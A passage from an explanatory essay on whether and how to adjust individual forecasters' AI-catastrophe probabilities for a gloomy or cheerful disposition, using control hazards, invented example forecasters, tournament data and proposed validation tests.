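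Even if we knew how much of the panel's variance comes from disposition, we would still have a lot of doubt about Marta's. Suppose disposition and belief each account for half the variance, and her intercept is exactly 1.18. The best estimate of her disposition is then 0.59 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the 95% range for her adjusted figure is about 5% to 27%. The top of that range is above her original answer because she could have a cheerful disposition and a very bleak view of civilisation.

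An analyst who has only the control answers should therefore report Marta's adjusted figure as 9.4% to 20%, and explain that the lower end applies if her whole intercept is disposition and the upper end if it is all belief. To narrow the range, the analyst needs evidence about her belief that civilisation is fragile.

### Extinction given a catastrophe

One possible measure of belief in fragility is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Someone who thinks humanity recovers well should give a low figure even if they expect catastrophes to be common. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives 30% for the experts and 11%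 for the superforecasters. The same calculation is possible for single hazards.

| Extinction median divided by catastrophe median | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 30% | 11% |
| AI | 25% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | 33% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war (experts from other fields) | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Natural pathogens | 1.2% | 0.2% |

If the experts differed only in having less faith in recovery, their figures should be higher by a similar amount in every row. The gap in log-odds is 0.3 for nuclear war but 3.7 for engineered pathogens. The groups probably disagree more about whether someone could design a pathogen that reaches everyone than about human resilience, although very few experts gave the pathogen figures. The gap for AI is 0.4, so beliefs about recovery can't explain much of the disagreement about AI extinction.

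Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, for the same reason that differences between medians are, so an analyst should calculate each forecaster's ratio from the tournament's public data.

Individual ratios still have two weaknesses as a measure of the fragility view. First, they cover only what happens after a catastrophe, whereas Marta's 20% is the chance of a catastrophe. Her views on how easily societies collapse and how badly they coordinate could have raised that figure, but her views on recovery should not have. Second, the ratio is itself a probability of a bad outcome, so a gloomy person will probably give a high one for the same reason they give high figures for everything else.

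### Asking about the belief directly

Researchers could ask forecasters about resilience and governance without mentioning any of the hazards. For example, they could ask how likely the population would be to return to its earlier size within 200 years if half of humanity died, or how likely most large countries are to sign a binding agreement on a new technological danger within five years of its discovery. These questions cover more of the belief that civilisation is fragile than the extinction ratio does. But pessimism can influence these answers too, so a high correlation between them and the control answers would not show that the intercept reflects belief rather than pessimism.

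Psychologists have tools for measuring beliefs this general. *Primal World Beliefs* (2019) introduces a questionnaire about the world's overall character, such as whether it is interesting or dangerous. The team collected candidate beliefs from sources that included tweets and historical texts, then used answers from several samples of people to find which beliefs go together. The belief that the world is dangerous is very close to the "global prior" that ramekin suspected was behind high AI figures. It counts as a belief because it could be true or false, but few people could say what evidence they have for it.

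Questions about everyday misfortunes may be more useful, because the fragility of civilisation has little to do with whether someone loses their luggage or breaks a wrist. Psychologists already measure pessimism in a similar way, by comparing the probabilities people give for bad events with those they give for good ones. Suppose Marta's answers to dozens of everyday questions are on average 0.44 log-odds units more pessimistic than the panel's, after allowing for her circumstances. If disposition affects these answers as much as it affects her answers about catastrophes, removing 0.44 units gives an AI figure of 14%, and the rest of her intercept is probably belief. The main weakness is the assumption that disposition affects both kinds of answer equally, since a person could worry little about everyday misfortunes but a great deal about catastrophes.

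Written reasons can also help, if the analyst checks whether the figures depend on them. Marta might write that she gives high figures because governments coordinate badly. The analyst could then ask her to redo all her figures assuming that governments coordinate well. If her nuclear and pandemic figures fall to the panel's level, then by her own reckoning the belief explains why they were higher. If they barely change, something else keeps them high. But people may misjudge how much they would change their minds, as the biology experts may have done when they predicted how much a more capable AI would raise their estimates.

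### What beliefs about the end of the world predict

The most direct evidence that general beliefs affect how people see many hazards comes from Matthew Billet and colleagues' *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). After six pilot studies, they surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. A 25-item questionnaire measured five dimensions of belief about the end of the world:

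- how soon it will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a god or other supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control the respondent has over it
- whether it will be good or bad

Nearly a third of the respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime.

Each respondent then answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risk was, and about 16% in how much of it they would tolerate. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action against the risks.

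Explaining 15% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. In the earlier example, AI and nuclear answers each had a variance of 12.25 and shared about 6.1 of it. If beliefs like these explained 15% of the variance in both answers and moved both in the same direction, they would account for 1.8 of the 6.1, or 30%. Treating 30% of Marta's intercept as belief would put her AI figure at 12%. This is only an illustration, because the survey measured the public's ratings of severity, not forecasters' probabilities.

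The design also limits what the study can show about intercepts. Since each respondent rated only one kind of risk, nobody can check whether people who gave it a high rating would have rated the other four highly too. Respondents also had different events in mind. Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some meant human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the physical destruction of the Earth.

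Whether such beliefs count as disposition or as a view depends partly on what the analyst wants to remove. The questionnaire measures something distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death, according to StudyFinds. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. On this evidence, they are mostly views. But most readers of an AI figure don't want it to include a belief that prophecy has fixed the date of the end. An analyst who removes the effect of that belief is rejecting an argument, and should say so instead of calling the adjustment a correction for temperament.

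### Could temperament produce the belief?

A belief in fragility may come from temperament. Anxious people may look for arguments like Bostrom's and Manheim's, remember them better and find them more convincing, while calm people may remember the 2,000 centuries of survival. Billet and colleagues' study can't rule this out, because it was observational and some deeper trait could produce both the beliefs and the responses to risk. Controlling for neuroticism helps less than it seems to, because questionnaires measure the trait imperfectly and so the control doesn't remove all of its influence.

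Even if temperament produced Marta's belief, her argument could still be sound, but other people may learn less from the fact that she accepts it. If she had an 80% chance of coming to believe in fragility whether or not civilisation was fragile, her belief gives others no evidence. If the chance was 80% in a fragile world and only 40% in a robust one, her belief should double their odds that the world is fragile. An analyst who wants to know what Marta thinks should leave the belief in her figure, whatever produced it. An analyst using her figure as evidence about AI should remove the part that she would have believed regardless, and should read her argument, which can be judged without knowing her temperament.

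Nielsen instead thinks these intuitions depend considerably on a person's expertise. Security experts, he says, are used to looking for vulnerabilities, and physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists have had neither experience. Such training is closer to evidence than to temperament, although anxious people may also be more likely to go into security. Nielsen himself assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, and came to doubt it as he took the opposite hypothesis seriously.

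An experiment could test how far arguments alone can change people's estimates. Researchers would measure forecasters' temperament, randomly assign them to read the case for either fragility or robustness, and then ask for their estimates about AI, supervolcanoes and everyday misfortunes. If the two groups' estimates differed for AI and supervolcanoes but not for misfortunes, that would show that arguments can create an intercept without any difference in temperament. If anxious people accepted only the case for fragility and calm people only the case for robustness, that would show that temperament determines which arguments persuade them.

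Real events provide a slower test, because someone whose view is based on arguments should revise their estimates for different hazards in different directions. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord judged that some risks had risen and others had fallen. He thought the invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war, and that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development. If a forecaster's figures all stayed high through the same years, an analyst would have more reason to treat the intercept as disposition.

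## How could anyone tell whether an adjusted figure is better than the raw one?

Researchers can tell only indirectly whether an adjusted figure is better than the raw one, because they won't know what happens by 2100 in time for the answer to be useful. Satopää and colleagues had 166 resolved questions and still saw no clear way to validate a bias term for each person, and an analyst estimating intercepts usually has no known outcomes. Researchers can still test parts of the method on short-range questions, on people whose mood they have changed, and on simulated forecasters whose temperament they know.

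An adjusted figure could be better than the raw one by being closer to the true probability of an AI catastrophe, or by more accurately reflecting what the person's evidence and beliefs imply. Marta's adjusted 9.4% could be better than her raw 20% in the second way even if the true probability is 30%.

Any test of the first kind of improvement must allow for the fact that moving forecasts towards the crowd usually makes them more accurate, whatever the reason for moving them. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* An adjustment that lowers high answers and raises low ones will gain some of this benefit even if the intercepts have nothing to do with disposition. Researchers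 should therefore compare adjusted forecasts with raw forecasts moved equally far towards the panel's typical answer without using control hazards.

### Do people with high intercepts overpredict bad events?

The most direct test uses forecasts of bad events that could happen within a few years, such as coups, epidemics and banking crises. Researchers would estimate each person's intercept from the control hazards, wait for the outcomes, and check whether people with high intercepts had overestimated the probability of these events.

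Suppose a test has 30 such events. People with high intercepts give each one a 20% chance, so they expect six to happen, while people with low intercepts give each a 5% chance and expect one or two. If three happen, the first group's estimates were too high and the second's too low, as disposition predicts. If six happen, the group that looked pessimistic was right, and adjusting its figures would have made them less accurate.

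Luck can strongly affect the result of this test. If 30 independent events each have a 10% chance, six or more will happen about 7% of the time. Real events are also linked, since one war can cause several of them, so a convincing test would need far more than 30 questions. Very rare events are even less informative. If one person gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the forecasts are 3 log-odds units apart.

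The 38 resolved tournament questions provide a rough version of the test. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates. If a gloomy temperament had raised people's long-run estimates and made their short-run forecasts worse, the most worried participants should have been less accurate.

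This is only weak evidence against disposition. Many of the questions were about topics like AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen, where it isn't clear which answer a gloomy person would give. An accuracy score also ignores the direction of the error, so people who are too gloomy or too cheerful can get the same score.

The questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful because they include the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Researchers could estimate every participant's intercept now and publish predictions about who will prove too pessimistic.

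### When a low figure comes from a mistake about AI

The clearest error in the tournament's resolved questions was that both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| AI result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
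| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A calm temperament doesn't explain these answers well, because an AI doing well in a mathematics competition is not a disaster. But someone who expects AI to improve slowly has a good reason to give a low figure for AI catastrophe by 2100. A superforecaster's low figure could therefore come from a mistaken belief about AI, and the adjustment wouldn't correct it. If the superforecaster gave ordinary answers on the control hazards, their intercept would be zero and the figure wouldn't change.

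If the people who underestimated AI also happen to give low figures for other hazards, the adjustment would raise their AI figures for the wrong reason. It could still pass a test on short-range AI questions, because raising those people's answers would make the answers more accurate. The short-range test should therefore leave out AI.

The forecasts of climate technology were wrong in the opposite direction. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts therefore expected more technological change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. This could be a general tendency to expect change, which is different from pessimism, but the climate experts and the AI experts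 were mostly different people.

Superforecasters have since changed their views on AI faster than temperament is likely to change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work has also moved from 2050 to 2047.

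Someone can expect AI to have a large impact without expecting a catastrophe. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. That difference could come from disposition or from beliefs about how well people will manage AI, but is unlikely to come from doubts about whether AI will be powerful.

### The same forecasters over a thousand years

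The 2023 adversarial collaboration is the best evidence that disagreement about AI is not purely dispositional. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the median figure for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 moved only from 25% to 20% among the 11 concerned participants and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the 11 sceptics.

The two groups nearly agreed about the chance of a bad outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10) over the next thousand years, but they expected it at different times.

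| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

If the concerned group added a fixed amount to the log-odds of every bad outcome, its figures should be higher than the sceptics' in every period, but after 2100 they are much lower. People who expect a disaster this century leave less probability for later ones, but this explains only part of the reversal. The medians roughly imply that the concerned group gave a 4.6% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 if none had happened by then, while the sceptics gave 13%.

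The gap between the groups also depends on the outcome. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, a gap of 6.5 log-odds units. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a gap of 2.8 units. For a large fall in well-being because people misused AI, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. Broadening the question from existential catastrophe to the whole list of outcomes reduces the gap for 2100 from 5.3 units to 1.9, and extending the date to 3023 reduces it to 0.4. Most of the apparent convergence therefore comes from asking about milder outcomes, and less from the longer period.

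A disagreement about the pace of change fits these answers better than a difference in pessimism does. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Rapid growth isn't obviously bad, so a tendency to expect bad outcomes would not explain that gap.

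The results do not rule out an effect of disposition. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed about existential catastrophe by 2100, so the gap was likely to be smaller on almost any other question. People may also give answers like 30% or 40% for the next thousand years because they have no idea, in which case similar answers would not mean similar beliefs. Disposition also need not shift every estimate by the same amount. An anxious person might feel that danger is near without thinking it more likely in the long run, which would produce much the same pattern as the one in the table.

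The collaboration also cannot show how much of the gap an adjustment should remove, because the participants did not forecast a set of hazards unrelated to AI. The closest question was whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would formally be at war with each other for at least a year by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this an 11.5% chance, but also said such a war would raise their figure for AI catastrophe from 25% to 40%. Such a war therefore shares a cause with AI catastrophe, which makes the question a poor control.

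### Predicting a hazard left out of the model

A researcher who has control hazards can leave one out, estimate each person's intercept from the others, and use it to predict that person's answer on the omitted hazard. If a general tendency exists, these predictions should be closer to people's actual answers than the panel's typical answer is.

Marta's answers on nuclear war and natural pandemics average 1.17 units above her panel's. With two controls and the same variances as before, the weight is two thirds, so the model predicts that her asteroid answer will be 0.78 units above the typical 0.003%, or about 0.0065%. She answered 0.01%, which is 0.43 units from the prediction and 1.20 from the panel's typical answer. For Felix, the prediction is off by 0.19 units and the typical answer by 1.10. If the predictions were usually no closer than the typical answers across a whole panel, there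 would be no general tendency to remove.

Satopää and colleagues used the same principle when they divided their questions into ten sets and repeatedly fitted the model to nine before testing it on the tenth. They compared the model's forecasts with real outcomes, whereas this test compares predictions with people's own answers, so anyone could run it on the tournament data now. Treating AI as the missing hazard would also help estimate the AI loading.

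Passing this test wouldn't show whether the intercepts reflect temperament or a belief that civilisation is fragile, unless they also predicted answers to questions about everyday misfortunes or an invented planet.

### Personality scales and stated reasons

If intercepts measure disposition, they should be higher among people who score high on anxiety or low on optimism, even when those people give the same reasons for their forecasts as others do. To test this, forecasters would complete personality questionnaires well before making any forecasts. Readers who had not seen the figures would then rate each forecaster's written reasons, for example by how strongly the reasons rely on weak governance or rapid AI progress.

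Suppose forecasters one standard deviation more anxious than average have intercepts 0.6 units higher, and the difference falls to 0.4 after the researchers account for stated reasons. If Marta were that anxious, removing 0.4 units would lower her AI figure from 20% to 14%, and removing 0.6 would lower it to 12%. The right amount depends on whether anxiety led people to their stated reasons. If the difference disappeared, that would be evidence against removing the intercept as disposition, but temperament could still be the source of the reasons.

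People may also be unable to report what affects their figures. In the collaboration, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Six of the 11 then lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six attributed this to growing attention from policymakers or the public. If people leave influences like this out of their written reasons, an analyst could mistake unstated beliefs for temperament.

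Nobody has run this test on AI forecasters. In its summary of the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and emailed more. Early reviewers suspected the concerned group was more open to new experience. The institute gives no personality test results, and neither conscientiousness nor openness is the same as gloom. One reader questioned whether the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments was an innate preference, since people who predict a break with the past need a theory to explain it, while those who expect continuity can point to history.

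The collaboration's 22 participants would have been too few anyway, because a study needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The forecasting data from Satopää and colleagues include enough people. Those participants took about two hours of psychological and political tests and answered a median of 36 questions each. If the tests measured anxiety or optimism, researchers could check whether either trait predicts overestimates of bad events, but not whether it affects forecasts about extinction.

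### Changing people's mood on purpose

Researchers can also create a temporary disposition and see whether the adjustment removes its effect. They would randomly assign half of a panel to read a sad news story like those in Johnson and Tversky's experiments, unrelated to any of the hazards, and the other half to read something neutral. Random assignment makes the two groups' beliefs about AI and civilisation similar on average, so any large difference between their answers should come from the story.

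Suppose the story raises every answer by 0.5 units, so that the typical AI answer rises from 5% to 8%. With three controls and a weight of three quarters, the adjustment should remove 0.375 units and bring the answer down to 5.6%. If the story instead raises AI answers by a full unit and the others by half a unit, the same adjustment leaves 9%, which would show that the AI loading is too low. The researchers have to measure both groups against the same typical answers, because comparing each group with its own average would automatically remove the story's effect and make the method seem to work perfectly.

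A second experiment could check for over-adjustment. Half of the participants, again chosen at random, would read real evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought. The adjustment should leave the effect of that evidence almost unchanged. If the evidence raises AI answers by 0.6 units and pandemic answers by 0.3, but doesn't affect the other two controls, the model will wrongly remove about 0.08 of the 0.6 units. A much larger loss would mean the controls were too closely related to AI.

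The weakness of both experiments is that reading a short story is very different from having a lifelong temperament. An adjustment that fails to remove the effect of a mood probably won't remove the effect of temperament either. But even if an adjustment works for mood, using it to remove the effect of temperament may also remove a lifelong belief in fragility.

### Simulated forecasters

Simulation is the only test in which researchers know the right answer for each forecaster. They invent forecasters with known temperaments and beliefs, generate their answers, and check whether the method recovers the AI figure each would have given without the effect of temperament.

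Satopää and colleagues tested their model this way, using 50 simulated experts in five groups with known biases. They varied the noise, the size of the biases and the number of questions, and generated 40 data sets for each combination. The model recovered the underlying probabilities to within about 3 percentage points on average. It did worse when the experts were underconfident, because treating an underconfident group as unbiased could put an estimate on the wrong side of 50%, and the later rescaling could not move it back. They therefore recommend using the group with the largest expected multiplier as the reference.

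For the intercept model, simple cases don't require a computer. Let τ² be the variance of the intercepts, *s* the share of it that comes from disposition, *w* the shrinkage weight, and *g* the fraction of each estimated intercept that the analyst removes. If disposition and general beliefs are unrelated, and both affect AI answers as much as control answers, the average squared error in the adjusted log-odds is

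*sτ² − 2gwsτ² + g²wτ²*

The first term is the error in the raw figures, which comes from leaving disposition in. The adjustment therefore helps only if *g* is less than 2*s*. With τ² equal to 1 and a weight of three quarters, the errors are as follows.

| Share of intercept variance that is disposition | Raw figure | Whole estimated intercept removed | Half of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
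| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Removing the whole estimated intercept makes figures better on average only if disposition accounts for more than half of the variance in intercepts. Adding control questions doesn't change this threshold. Removing half of the estimated intercept helps on average whenever disposition's share is above a quarter, and does much less damage if adjusting is a mistake. An analyst who doesn't know the share therefore has a good reason to remove only part of the estimated intercept.

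Simulations are more useful for complicated cases, such as when anxious people are also more likely to believe in fragility or when some people answer zero. They show how the method performs if the assumptions are right, but not what share of real people's intercepts comes from disposition.

### Reporting an adjusted figure

No test can settle which figure is right, so an analyst should limit their own freedom to choose the result and make it easy for others to check. The plan published in advance should fix the control questions, the comparison panel, the loadings, the amount of shrinkage and the treatment of zeros. With only three sets of controls, three weights, two panels and two treatments of zeros, an analyst could produce 36 adjusted figures for the same person and sincerely come to prefer the one that looked most reasonable.

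The raw figure should always appear beside the adjusted one, along with results from several sets of controls. Suppose Yusuf, another invented forecaster, gives 10% for AI. His answers are 2.0 units above the panel's on nuclear war, 0.2 above on pandemics and 0.4 below on supervolcanoes.

| Controls used | Yusuf's AI figure |
|---|---|
| None (raw figure) | 10% |
| Nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes | 6.6% |
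| Nuclear war and pandemics | 5.1% |
| Nuclear war and supervolcanoes | 6.1% |
| Pandemics and supervolcanoes | 11% |

A reader who saw only the 6.6% would not know that the reduction depends entirely on Yusuf's answer about nuclear war. He may have a particular reason for that answer, and the analyst could ask him about it. The report should also give the range of results under different assumptions about how much of the intercept is belief, and a margin of error that reflects the small number of controls.

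Publishing the individual answers lets other people try different analytic choices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the participants' forecasts from the 2023 project, under aliases, and the analysis code. An analyst who adjusts AI figures should publish the control answers in the same way, including those from any control the plan left out of the main result.
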